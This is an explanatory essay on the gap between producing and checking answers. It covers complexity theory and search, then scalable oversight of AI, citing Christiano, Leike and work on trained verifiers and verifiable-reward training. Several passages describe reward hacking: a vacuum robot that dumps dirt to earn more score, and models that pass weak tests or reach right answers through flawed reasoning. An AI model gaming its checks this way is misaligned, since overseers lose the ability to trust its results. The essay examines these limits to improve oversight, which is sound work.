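# The prover-verifier gap in AI: when checking an answer is harder than producing one, and how a stronger verifier might be built

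## What it means to produce an answer and to check one

The prover-verifier gap exists when an AI system can produce output that the people or programs that depend on it cannot reliably judge. The terms "prover" and "verifier" come from theoretical computer science. A prover proposes an answer, plan, program or proof, and a verifier accepts or rejects it. The verifier may be a person, an ordinary program or another AI model. When a language model writes a thousand lines of code for a bank, the model is the prover and the engineer who must approve the code is the verifier. Her approval means little unless she can tell good code from bad. If she can, the model can be useful even if it makes many mistakes. Cook, who consults on evaluating language models, argues more generally in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that unreliable solutions from generative AI are tolerable where verifying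 a solution is far easier than generating it.

Checking an answer can be harder than producing it, although people often assume that checking is easier. For example, multiplying the primes 101 and 103 takes a few seconds and gives 10,403, a product of exactly two primes. Someone who is given only 10,403 can confirm that it is such a product by dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, but this is tedious because the first prime that divides it is 101, the twenty-sixth prime.

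With two primes of 1,000 digits each, the size Cook uses, a computer still multiplies them in a split second. But the number of primes to try is now itself almost a thousand digits long. There are faster methods than trial division, but *Integer factorization and Riemann's hypothesis* (2020) notes that nobody knows a method for ordinary, non-quantum computers whose running time stays manageable as the numbers grow. There is also no obvious fast way to count the prime factors without finding them, since mathematicians suspect that it would soon lead to a fast way to find them. A quick test will show the recipient that the number is not prime, but not whether it has two prime factors or five.

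If the sender includes the two factors with the number, the recipient can multiply them, compare the result with the number, and test each factor for primality. The claim and the number are the same as before, but the check has gone from hopeless to trivial. Extra material that makes an answer quick to check is called a certificate.

### Five tasks under one name

Someone who receives only the number and someone who also receives its factors are both "checking", but they do very different work. The word is also used for at least three other tasks.

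Judging a bare answer means deciding whether it is correct from the answer alone, which is sometimes possible. In Cook's example, one can substitute a proposed solution into a differential equation and see whether it works, regardless of how it was found. No such check is available for the long product of two primes.

A certificate shifts work from the verifier to the prover. Cook mentions certificates for large primes and for linear programming (finding the best value of a quantity under straight-line constraints), where a powerful machine might find the optimum and a phone might confirm it. A certificate need not reveal everything the prover knows. Some cryptographic protocols require one party to convince another that a number is a product of two distinct primes, and *Hashing solutions instead of generating problems* (Auerbach and Poettering, 2018) proposes two new procedures for doing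 so. *Factoring Primes to Factor Moduli* (Vitto, 2022) describes a certificate made of an elliptic curve, a kind of equation whose solutions one can add together, and some points on that curve. Anyone can use it to confirm that the number has exactly two prime factors without being told either one. But such certificates need careful design. Vitto also factored a 1,084-digit number that had gone unfactored since 2005, because its published certificate included one divisor too many.

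Confirming that no fault exists anywhere is much more demanding. Vitto's main result is a way to choose a prime so that anyone who knows a secret list of numbers can recover that prime from its product with another prime. A certificate that the product has exactly two prime factors would be valid, but an encryption key made from the product could still be broken by anyone who held the list. The buyer of a key wants to know that it has no weakness of any kind, which the certificate doesn't establish. Similarly, one crash proves that a program has a bug, but a thousand clean runs don't prove that it has none, because all the other inputs remain untested.

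Checking that an answer is the best possible means confirming that no better one exists. Sometimes this is easy. For example, 10,403 is the smallest product of two different three-digit primes, because it is the product of the two smallest, 101 and 103. Most claims of this kind have no proof this short. A delivery firm can quickly measure its route through 200 towns, but to know that the route is the shortest, it has to rule out every other order of visiting them. Linear programming is an exception, because an optimal solution can come with a certificate of optimality.

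The remaining task is judging against a standard nobody has written down. People can defend a view on whether 10,403 is a good example for a beginner, but no procedure settles the question. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, put such judgments in an "aesthetic" class, separate from factual and computational ones, and observe that people recognise the quality of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it, let alone match it. Judging whether a summary is fair or a piece of advice is wise is a similar task. Such judgments may be easy to make, but it is hard to show that they are right because there is no written standard to compare them with.

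A single piece of work can need several kinds of checking. In November 2026, a 70-page paper credited to an internal research model at the AI company Anthropic claimed to prove a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about how much computation a certain matrix calculation requires. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the proof passed Lean, a computer language in which software checks every step. Anthropic's files describe a further check with a separately written program, so the steps have a certificate. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, no human mathematician had checked the proof, and Lean confirms only the statements in the formal files. Passing Lean does not establish that those statements mean what the paper says they mean, which requires comparing the formal text with what was intended.

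### P, NP, co-NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are, makes some of these differences precise. It sorts yes-or-no questions by how fast the work of answering them grows with their length *n*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant times some fixed power of *n* steps, such as *n*³. For *n* = 100, *n*³ is a million, whereas 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. Theorists use "polynomial" as a rough stand-in for "fast".

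P is the class of questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. "Is this number prime?" belongs to P, although for decades nobody could prove it. Agrawal and his colleagues published a fast test in 2004, which MathWorld's *Composite Number Problem* describes as an unexpected discovery.

NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a verifier can check in polynomial time. One example is whether the points in a network can be coloured red, green or blue so that no line connects two points of the same colour. If they can, a valid colouring is the certificate, and the verifier checks it by comparing the colours at the two ends of each line. Finding such a colouring may be far harder, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that works for every network.

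co-NP is the mirror image: every "no" has a short certificate. "Is it impossible to colour this network with three colours?" belongs here, because a single colouring refutes the claim. If the claim is true, the obvious proof goes through every colouring, and a network of 100 points has about 5 × 10⁴⁷ of them. Nobody has found a short proof that works in general, and most theorists doubt that one exists. Claims that something contains no fault tend to have this shape.

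PSPACE is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. The question is whether the player to move can force a win from a given position, on a board of any size. The answer is "yes" if the player has a move such that, for every reply, they have another move, and so on until they win. One winning sequence of moves proves little, because the opponent could have played differently, and a full strategy that covers every reply can be too long to write out. A verifier can still confirm answers of this kind if it may question a powerful prover over many rounds.

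P lies inside both NP and co-NP, and both lie inside PSPACE. Nobody has published an accepted proof that any two of the four differ. Whether P equals NP is the most famous of these open questions, and most specialists expect the answer to be no. On 28 November 2026, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported rumors of unpublished breakthroughs by AI models in the Axios article *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, but the article still treated a solution to P versus NP as hypothetical. The Valiant conjecture that the Anthropic paper addresses is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, and proving it would leave P versus NP open.

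The saying that checking is easier than solving is nearly the definition of NP with a conjecture added. NP includes only questions whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly, and the conjecture, P ≠ NP, is that some of those questions cannot be solved quickly. If the conjecture is true, the saying holds for those questions. This reasoning does not extend to problems outside NP. If no short proofs of uncolourability exist, P ≠ NP gives no reason to expect that anyone can check such a claim quickly, and the same goes for forced wins at Hex. Questions with no written standard fall outside the classification altogether. Even within NP, the saying depends on P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. Davidson and colleagues trace one kind of gap to P versus NP and call generating "provably harder" than checking for many problems, which is a stronger claim than the mathematics currently supports.

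For any fixed question, checking can never be harder than solving, because a verifier who knows how to solve the question can ignore the certificate and do so. Confirming that a number is the product of two primes can still be harder than producing such a number, because the producer chooses what to build instead of solving a problem set by someone else. A person who multiplies 101 by 103 knows the result's properties from having built it, while the recipient has to determine them without knowing how the number was made. Similarly, a programmer can write a program that is sure to halt without being able to tell whether other people's programs will.

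The question about two primes is in both NP and co-NP. An archived reference article, *Integer factorization*, explains why this is true of a similar question, whether a number *N* has a factor no larger than some limit *M*. The prover can prove "yes" by showing the factor, and "no" by listing all the prime factors of *N*, every one of them larger than *M*. The verifier multiplies the list together and tests each entry for primality. No false list can pass, because every number has only one prime factorisation. The same list settles whether *N* has exactly two prime factors, so a certificate exists in the opening example, but nobody sent it to the recipient. Requiring the prover to send certificates solves that problem, but doesn't help with claims where nobody knows what a short certificate would look like.

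### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can err by rejecting a right answer or by accepting a wrong one. Complexity theorists call a verifier complete if it accepts right answers that an honest prover presents properly, and sound if it does not accept wrong answers, whatever the prover does. The procedure that multiplies the factors and tests them for primality is both complete and sound. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

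A verifier's accuracy can be misleading on its own. If one candidate answer in ten is wrong, a verifier that approves everything is right 90 per cent of the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy a verifier would get by always giving the more common verdict.

Many verifiers in complexity theory toss coins and can make mistakes. Under one standard definition, a verifier must accept a true claim, properly presented, with probability at least 2/3, and a false one with probability at most 1/3. Repeating the check reduces the error. Suppose a verifier never rejects a true claim and accepts a false one half the time. If it runs twenty times and accepts only when every run accepts, the chance that it accepts a false claim is less than one in a million. This works because each run uses fresh coin tosses, but a reviewer who overlooks a certain kind of mistake will probably overlook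 it on the twentieth reading too.

Soundness must hold "whatever the prover does", so it also differs from a good test score, which is an average over the wrong answers the test happened to contain. Davidson and colleagues point out that a model will reject "The capital of France is Banana" much more easily than "The capital of France is London". A verifier that rejects every absurd answer may still do badly on plausible wrong ones, and training a prover to get its answers accepted can favour exactly the errors that its verifier misses.

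A stronger verifier is one that accepts fewer wrong answers from the same prover. Its strength can come from more computation, more knowledge or a better procedure. With the products of primes, the recipient could use a faster computer to factor somewhat larger numbers, or could already know the factors. The primality test of 2004 is an example of a better procedure.

### Two opposite senses of "gap"

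Researchers in this area use "gap" in two opposite senses. Davidson and colleagues study a "generation-verification gap", or GV-gap, meaning that language models often verify answers better than they generate them. For example, a model may correctly say yes to "Is Paris the capital of France?" but fail to produce "Paris" when asked for the capital. A large gap in this sense is useful to anyone who hopes to improve a model's answers using its own judgment. The other sense refers to how far a verifier falls short of the prover it is supposed to judge, which is a problem when the gap is large.

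From here on, "GV-gap" means only the measured improvement in a model's results from using a verifier's scores to filter or reweight its answers. It is positive when checking helps. "Prover-verifier gap" means how far a verifier falls short of reliably judging what its prover can produce.

The GV-gap and the prover-verifier gap can both be large at once. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 programming tasks on its first attempt, and 75 when it picks the best of several attempts by its own scores. Its GV-gap is 15 points. If the engineer who must approve the programs can reliably judge only the 40 simplest, the prover-verifier gap is large too. The model's skill at ranking its own work doesn't narrow that gap, because the engineer still has to decide whether to trust the ranking.

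People who disagree about how to supervise AI tend to disagree on two questions. The first is what kind of checking the job requires. If an overseer mostly needs to confirm claims that come with certificates, including another system's claim that a particular line of code is faulty, the work is like checking a factorization by multiplying the factors. But if the overseer has to be sure that a plan conceals no harm anywhere, or that it is good by a standard nobody has managed to write down, the theory of P and NP gives little reason to expect checking to be easier than producing. The second question is whether more computation, more knowledge or a better procedure can make a weak verifier strong enough to judge a prover that knows things the verifier does not.

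## Search and inference in Russell and Norvig's textbook

Russell and Norvig (2021) cover AI from search and logic to robotics in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that more than 1,400 schools have used. They don't discuss the prover-verifier gap by that name, but they define exactly what counts as a solution to a search problem and what it means for one sentence to follow from others, and they report how much work it takes to establish either. These definitions and results show where checking an answer becomes harder than producing one, even when the rules are exact and nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

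### The goal test as a free verifier

Search means looking for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. In *Solving Problems by Searching*, a chapter of the third edition (2010), Russell and Norvig define a search problem by five components:

- the initial state
- the actions available in each state
- a transition model, which gives the state that results from each action
- a goal test, which determines whether a state is a goal
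- a path cost, which assigns a number to each sequence of actions

The fourth edition uses a set of goal states and a function called IS-GOAL, which does the same job as the goal test.

The goal test is a verifier, and whoever formulates the problem supplies it before the search begins. The search program, which is the prover, applies the test to one state after another and stops when a state passes. The program therefore uses the same criterion for success as the person who will use the answer.

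Running this verifier often takes very little computation. The 8-queens problem is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. If a program may put each queen on any empty square, it has 64 choices for the first queen, 63 for the second and so on down to 57, which makes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ placement sequences. Checking one finished board takes at most 28 comparisons, one for each pair of queens.

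The contrast between these two numbers overstates how hard the puzzle is. There are 92 correct boards, and the queens can be placed in any order, so about one sequence in 48 million works. *Solving Problems by Searching* also gives a better formulation, with only 2,057 states, in which the program fills the columns from left to right and never places a queen on an attacked square. This is better because the program applies part of the check to unfinished boards, so it never explores the boards that would follow from a bad start.

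With 100 queens, the same change reduces roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ states to about 10⁵², still far too many to go through, while checking an arrangement takes only 4,950 comparisons. Yet Russell and Norvig mention a simple algorithm that solves the puzzle with a million queens "with ease". The puzzle is good evidence that some answers take little computation to check, but the number of candidates is a poor guide to how hard it is to produce an answer.

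Some checks in search problems take a lot of computation. When a robot assembles an electric motor, the planning program has to check whether each part can physically go in at its place in the sequence. Russell and Norvig describe this check, even for a single step, as a difficult geometrical search problem in its own right.

### Checking that a route arrives and that it is the shortest

Their main example is a driver going from Arad to Bucharest with a simplified map of Romania that has 20 towns and 23 roads. Suppose someone proposes the route Arad–Sibiu–Rimnicu Vilcea–Pitesti–Bucharest. The driver can check that it reaches Bucharest, and how long it is, by looking up four roads and adding their lengths: 140 + 80 + 97 + 101 = 418 km.

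Checking that no other route is shorter means ruling out every alternative. The best-known algorithm for finding a shortest route with that guarantee is A* (pronounced "A-star"). For each partial route, which ends at some town *n*, A* computes

*f*(*n*) = *g*(*n*) + *h*(*n*),

where *g*(*n*) is the distance driven so far and *h*(*n*) is an estimate of the distance that remains. The estimate is called a heuristic, and here it is the straight-line distance to Bucharest. A* keeps a list of partial routes that it has not yet extended, called the frontier, and always extends the one with the lowest *f*. It accepts a route to Bucharest only when that route has the lowest *f* on the list.

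| Town whose entry A* takes from the frontier | *g* + *h* = *f* (km) | New entries on the frontier, with their *f* |
|---|---|---|
| Arad | 0 + 366 = 366 | Sibiu 393, Timisoara 447, Zerind 449 |
| Sibiu | 140 + 253 = 393 | Rimnicu Vilcea 413, Fagaras 415, Arad 646, Oradea 671 |
| Rimnicu Vilcea | 220 + 193 = 413 | Pitesti 417, Craiova 526, Sibiu 553 |
| Fagaras | 239 + 176 = 415 | Bucharest 450, Sibiu 591 |
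| Pitesti | 317 + 100 = 417 | Bucharest 418, Rimnicu Vilcea 607, Craiova 615 |
| Bucharest | 418 + 0 = 418 | None, because A* accepts this route |

After the fourth step, A* has a complete route of 450 km through Fagaras. It can't accept this route yet, because the entry for Pitesti is 417, so a route through Pitesti might be as short as 417 km. Extending that entry produces a route of 418 km. The lowest of the other entries is now Timisoara at 447. Any route that A* has not examined must begin with one of the partial routes on the frontier, and none of those can reach Bucharest in less than 447 km, so the 418 km route is the shortest.

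This argument requires an admissible heuristic, one that never overestimates the remaining distance. Straight-line distance is admissible because no road between two points is shorter than the straight line. Suppose the table of estimates wrongly gave 140 km for Pitesti, where the true remaining distance is 101 km. The entry for Pitesti would then be 457 km, and A* would accept the 450 km route as the shortest. That route would pass the goal test because it reaches Bucharest, but it would not be the shortest.

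Russell and Norvig add that A* is "optimally efficient" if the heuristic is also consistent, meaning that the estimate never drops by more than the length of the road travelled. Apart from ties, no algorithm is guaranteed to extend fewer partial routes than A* if it also extends routes from the start, uses the same heuristic and always finds the best route. Their reason is that any algorithm that skips a node with *f*(*n*) below the length of the best route risks missing that route.

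Fagaras illustrates this. It is not on the best route, so extending it doesn't help find that route and serves only to verify that the route is the shortest. Until A* examines the roads out of Fagaras, it has only a lower bound of 176 km on the remaining distance. The road to Bucharest turns out to be 211 km long, but if it had been 176 km, the route through Fagaras would have been 415 km long, shorter than the other. A program that skipped Fagaras would give the right answer on this map but the wrong one on a map with the shorter road, even though the two maps would have looked identical up to that point.

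### What a certificate of optimality would contain

A prover could spare the verifier this search by sending a certificate. One option is the record of the search, though checking it takes about as much work as repeating the search. The record would contain the five extended entries, every road out of those towns, and the ten entries left on the frontier, all at 447 or more. The verifier would confirm that no road is missing, that the sums are right and that the estimates are admissible.

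Another certificate assigns a number to each town, with 418 for Arad and 0 for Bucharest, so that the numbers of two towns joined by a road never differ by more than the length of that road in kilometres. The true distances to Bucharest have this property. Sibiu gets 278 and Fagaras gets 211, a difference of 67, and the road between them is 99 km long. Along any route from Arad to Bucharest, the number falls from 418 to 0 by at most one per kilometre, so every route is at least 418 km long. The verifier compares 23 pairs of numbers, and the check is the same however the numbers were found. The straight-line distances also have this property, but Arad's is 366, so by themselves they prove only that no route is shorter than 366 km.

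Such a certificate needs a number for every state. That is manageable for 20 towns, but the 24-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 5 × 5 grid, has around 10²⁵ states. Recording the search is also impractical for many such problems, because the number of states A* examines usually grows exponentially with the length of the solution. In the simplest case Russell and Norvig analyse, the work grows like *b* raised to the power *εd*, where *b* is the number of choices at each step, *d* is the number of steps in the best solution and *ε* is the relative error of the heuristic. Three choices per step, a 40-step solution and estimates that are half the true value give 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, whereas confirming that the solution works takes 40 steps.

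But A* is optimally efficient only within one family of algorithms, and a different procedure can sometimes do far better. *Solving Problems by Searching* gives an example in which an agent can clean any square of a floor in one action, without traveling to it. Thirty dirty squares make 2³⁰ possible sets of cleaned squares, about a billion. If the heuristic underestimates the number of remaining actions by just one at every state short of the goal, A* has to go through essentially all of these sets before it can establish that a plan is the shortest. A person can see that thirty dirty squares need at least thirty actions, so no plan can be shorter than one with thirty actions.

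No such shortcut is likely to exist for every problem. *Classical Planning*, another chapter of the third edition, covers the blocks world, in which a robot arm stacks cubes on a table. A working plan is easy to produce by moving every block to the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. Deciding whether a plan with at most *k* steps exists is NP-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in NP. Deciding that no shorter plan exists is correspondingly among the hardest problems in co-NP, so theorists don't expect such claims to have short proofs in general. Russell and Norvig conclude that "optimal planning is usually hard, but sub-optimal planning is sometimes easy".

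A verifier can often avoid a hard check by testing for a weaker requirement. The delivery firm with 200 towns to visit faces the travelling salesperson problem, which Russell and Norvig state in two versions. The task in one is to find a tour that costs less than some limit *C*, and in the other to find the cheapest tour. If the firm knows how much it can spend, it needs only the first version, though it gives up any assurance that it isn't overpaying.

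### Entailment and proof

Logical inference has a similar asymmetry. *Logical agents*, the lecture slides accompanying the textbook's chapter on logic, defines a knowledge base as a set of sentences in a formal language. A knowledge base entails a sentence if the sentence is true in every world where the knowledge base is true. In propositional logic, the simplest kind, a world, or model, assigns true or false to each of a finite number of symbols.

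The slides use a cave divided into squares, some of which contain pits. Every square next to a pit has a breeze. An explorer notices no breeze in square [1,1] and then a breeze in [2,1]. Three neighbouring squares are unknown, [1,2], [2,2] and [3,1], and each may or may not contain a pit, which makes eight possible models. Since there was no breeze in [1,1], there is no pit in [1,2]. The breeze in [2,1] means that there is a pit in [2,2], in [3,1] or in both, which leaves three models. Square [1,2] is safe in all three, so the knowledge base entails that it is safe. The knowledge base does not entail that [2,2] is safe, because that square is safe in only one of the three models.

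To refute the claim that [2,2] must be safe, a prover needs only one model that fits the observations and has a pit there. The verifier substitutes the model's values into the sentences and works out each "and", "or" and "not". To confirm by the same method that [1,2] must be safe, the verifier has to check all eight models. The number of models doubles with each new symbol. With 60 symbols there are more than 10¹⁸, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 36 years.

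A proof can replace this enumeration. An inference procedure derives new sentences from a knowledge base. It is sound if it derives only entailed sentences, and complete if it can derive every entailed sentence. Completeness is harder to achieve for an inference procedure than for a verifier, because the procedure has to find the derivation itself.

The finished derivation is a certificate that a verifier can check step by step. For example, the resolution rule allows the step from "there is a pit in [1,3] or [2,2]" and "there is no pit in [2,2]" to "there is a pit in [1,3]", and a verifier can confirm this step by comparing the three lines. The time needed to check a whole proof this way depends on the proof's length, not on how long the prover spent finding it. Proof assistants such as Lean rely on this.

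A proof of entailment may be very long. Propositional entailment is co-NP-complete, so any question in co-NP can be translated quickly into a question about entailment. If every entailed sentence had a short proof, so would every true claim in co-NP, such as the claim that a particular network can't be coloured with three colours. NP and co-NP would then be the same class, which most theorists doubt. For resolution, Armin Haken proved in 1985 that some simple families of true statements have only exponentially long proofs. A verifier that requires a proof remains sound, but in practice it will reject some true claims because nobody can supply a proof short enough to check.

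One way around this is to let the prover write only Horn clauses. A Horn clause is either a single symbol or a rule of the form "if A and B and C, then D". A procedure called forward chaining can then find every symbol the knowledge base entails, in time proportional to the size of the knowledge base. This lets the verifier answer both "yes" and "no" without a certificate. But Horn clauses can't express "there is a pit in [2,2] or in [3,1]", which is what the explorer learned from the breeze.

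First-order logic removes such restrictions and adds objects, relations, "all" and "some", so that one sentence can be about infinitely many things, such as all whole numbers. A verifier can no longer go through every model, but *Logical agents* notes that a sound and complete inference procedure still exists. For example, a program can generate every possible proof in order of length and check each one. It will eventually reach a proof if the knowledge base entails the sentence, but it may run forever if not.

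Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed in 1936 that no program can avoid this problem and correctly answer "yes" or "no" in every case, so entailment in first-order logic is semidecidable. *Classical Planning* uses the same term for planning problems with infinitely many states, because an algorithm exists that stops with the right answer whenever there is a plan but may never stop when there is none.

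If a verifier searches for a year without finding a proof, that shows only that none of the proofs it tried works. It can't calculate in advance how long to search, because a computable limit on the length of the shortest proof would turn the search into a test that always ends, and Church and Turing proved that no such test exists. A prover can sometimes establish a "no" by describing a small world in which the knowledge base is true and the sentence is false. But some knowledge bases are true only in infinite worlds, which nobody can write out in full. The same limit applies to claims about software, because Turing's proof translates questions about whether a machine will ever print a certain symbol into questions about entailment.

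### What the formalism assumes

All of this assumes that the goal test and the model of the world are correct. The certificate for the 418 km route is a proof about the map, so it would still hold if the road between Sibiu and Rimnicu Vilcea were closed and the route were useless. The road from Arad to Sibiu is 140 km long in the third edition and 140 miles long in the fourth, and no search of either map could show which is right. Russell and Norvig note that when the model is correct and every action has a known result, the agent can carry out its plan without observing its surroundings. When the model may be wrong, they recommend that the agent watch for problems as it carries out the plan.

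The fourth edition gives more attention to the possibility that the objective is wrong. Russell and Norvig write in the preface that earlier editions defined the goal of AI as building systems that try to maximise expected utility, with the objective supplied by human designers. They now call this the "standard model" and consider it inadequate in the long run because it requires a fully specified objective. Chess and shortest-path problems come with an objective built in, but most real tasks do not. If a self-driving car's only objective were safety, for example, its best choice would be to stay in the garage.

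One of Russell and Norvig's examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that scores points for the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. It can get a high score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The score correctly measures how much dirt the robot picked up, but it is an unsound test of what the owner wanted, a clean floor. A better search algorithm would only make the robot more likely to find the trick. Russell and Norvig suggest rewarding the robot for each clean square at each moment. More generally, they recommend that designers measure the result they want in the world rather than the behaviour they expect to produce it.

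Russell and Norvig don't think careful wording solves the whole problem. For most of the book they assume that designers can specify the performance measure correctly, and they acknowledge that almost all of its technical material belongs to this standard model. But they warn of the "King Midas problem", named after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got exactly that. As an alternative, they propose machines that pursue human objectives but are uncertain what those objectives are. Such a machine has a reason to ask permission, to learn from what people choose and to let them switch it off.

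This proposal removes the need for a complete goal test at the start, but it makes the machine depend on people's judgments while it works. If the machine asks permission for a plan that its owner can't evaluate, it learns little from the answer about whether the plan is good. Russell and Norvig add that learning objectives from people is difficult because people's preferences are hard to infer from their choices and may not be consistent, either within one person or across a group.

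## The view that checking is usually easier

Some researchers who work on supervising AI expect people to be able to judge much more than they can produce. They claim that, for the tasks people would want to delegate, judging a useful answer takes less work than making one, and that a person can send back an answer that is too hard to judge. They don't claim that all checking is easy, so their view is compatible with the limits that complexity theory places on checking. No program can determine for every other program whether it halts, but a customer who needs a program that halts can refuse any that doesn't obviously do so.

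### Delegation and finding faults

Paul Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that in his experience of research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he understands to argue that people couldn't verify the most important things an AI system might propose, such as contributions to alignment research. Christiano calls this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident".

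The post gives little argument for this, but Christiano gave examples in discussions with critics, including the researcher John Wentworth. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Running a computer chip to see whether it works is far easier than designing it. Investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort it took to commit. Christiano attaches conditions to some of his examples. He says checking software is easier than writing it if the reviewer can use the program, get a clear explanation of how it works and have the programmer supply good tests. In that case the prover does part of the verifier's work, as it does when it sends a certificate.

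Security seems to be a counterexample, because an attacker needs only one hole while a reviewer has to examine the whole program. Christiano answers that a hole is easy to confirm once someone points it out, since the finder can demonstrate an attack. He therefore expects AI systems to help people supervise other AI systems, and in the 2022 post he suggests using training to search for a system that raises "compelling objections" to other systems' proposals.

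This reply replaces the claim that a program has no holes with the claim that it has a particular hole, which is easier to check. A reviewer with a good fault-finding assistant can confirm every fault it reports, but a lack of reported faults is reassuring only if the assistant would have found and reported any serious one. Christiano writes that the point about verification isn't part of his central plans for alignment, and he thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will permanently disempower humanity.

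### Leike's assumption

Jan Leike's research programme rests on the same premise. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed training one model to predict a user's judgments and then training an AI system to score well by that model. The paper assumes that for many tasks "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior", whether difficulty is measured by labour, effort or the number of insights required. If so, people can train systems to do tasks that people couldn't do themselves. The assumption also supports recursive reward modelling, in which people judge each new system with help from earlier ones.

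Leike and colleagues note an exception for questions with few possible answers. Anyone can answer "Does this drug damage the liver?" by guessing, but judging the answer may take a full investigation. They say the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because evaluating an explanation is typically easier than producing it. That works when checking the explanation would expose any wrong answer, as with a list of prime factors, but a well-written medical argument for a wrong answer might pass.

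Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, offers everyday evidence that checking is easier than producing. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build, and employers assess staff in much less time than the staff spend working. His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper for it takes more than 1,000 hours by his estimate, while four three-hour reviews take 12 hours in total. Separate committees still agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time.

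The figure is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 per cent of the time. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since they may share blind spots. Leike limits his conclusion to writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. He says the evidence doesn't prove the same of alignment research, though he thinks it points strongly that way. He adds that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else. That would be bad for human researchers too, but it isn't a reason to think that evaluating alignment research is easier.

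In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) describes a language model that writes an entire code base. People miss many bugs in code, so a human reviewer can't reliably judge the result alone. A second model points out a possible bug, giving an input that triggers it and the line where the program does something unintended. The reviewer only has to check that claim. Leike acknowledges that the reviewer and the second model may still miss some bugs, and that demonstrating a bug may take a test so complicated that the reviewer needs help to check it.

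Leike usually qualifies his claim that evaluation is easier. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that it is easier "for a lot of tasks that we care about", and he lists exceptions such as handwritten signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate. He also calls it an open question how much easier evaluation remains when the evaluator can't try things out. For example, a reviewer can't safely run a program that might contain malicious code, and Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw. This also matters for Christiano's examples, since the buyer of a chip learns the most by running it.

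### Verifiers for school mathematics

OpenAI put the premise into practice in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). The researchers collected 8,500 school problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. They trained one model, the generator, on worked solutions and had it make 100 attempts at each training problem. They marked each attempt right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those marks. For a new problem, the generator wrote 100 attempts and the verifier picked the one it scored highest.

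With enough training data, a generator and verifier with 6 billion parameters each (the numbers that training adjusts) did slightly better than a single model with 175 billion. Cobbe and colleagues explained the benefit partly by "verification being a simpler task than generation in general", although they didn't test that claim directly. The smaller system also used more computation. Writing its 100 attempts takes roughly three times as much as writing one with the larger model, before the verifier reads any of them. So the experiment shows that a verifier can turn extra computation into better answers, but not that checking takes little computation. The general claim has since needed qualification. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), lists cases where checking can take longer than doing the task, such as fact-checking an essay.

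### How a checker becomes a training signal

The 2021 verifier chose among finished answers and left the generator unchanged. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a checker to change the generator itself. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the method under that name and described it as a simplified form of earlier ones. It replaces a learned model of human preferences with a program that checks answers. Training repeats these steps:

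1. Developers choose a question for which they have a correct answer or a set of tests.
2. The model writes several attempts, each ending in a final answer.
3. The program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the tests, and gives the attempt a reward of 1 or 0.
4. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward.
5. The algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts with a positive result become more likely and attempts with a negative result become less likely.

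Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it from each reward gives +0.75 for a right attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model sometimes but not always gets right.

*DéjàQ* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to maximise as the average over questions *x* and answers *y* of

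*r*(*x*, *y*) − *βD*,

where *r* is the reward, *D* measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, and *β* sets how heavily that movement counts. The second term discourages the model from changing more than it needs to.

If a checker can recognise a correct solution, nobody has to show the model how to find one, so training can produce methods that the developers don't know. The checker usually relies on knowledge that someone supplied in advance, such as an answer key.

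But the reward depends only on what the checker examines. In the version that *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes, the program extracts the final answer and ignores the reasoning. A model that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out gets the full reward. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025), every word or word fragment in a response receives the same reward, so training reinforces both errors along with the rest.

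*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as areas where a program can suitably check a model's answers. According to the book, this method fails only when a model finds incorrect answers that pass the check, for example by exploiting weak tests. Replacing human judgments with a program removes the errors of a learned reward model, but the program can still accept wrong answers.

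### Verifier's law

Wei uses this kind of training to explain where AI improves fastest. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He gives five conditions for verifiability:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
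- a verifier can check many solutions at once
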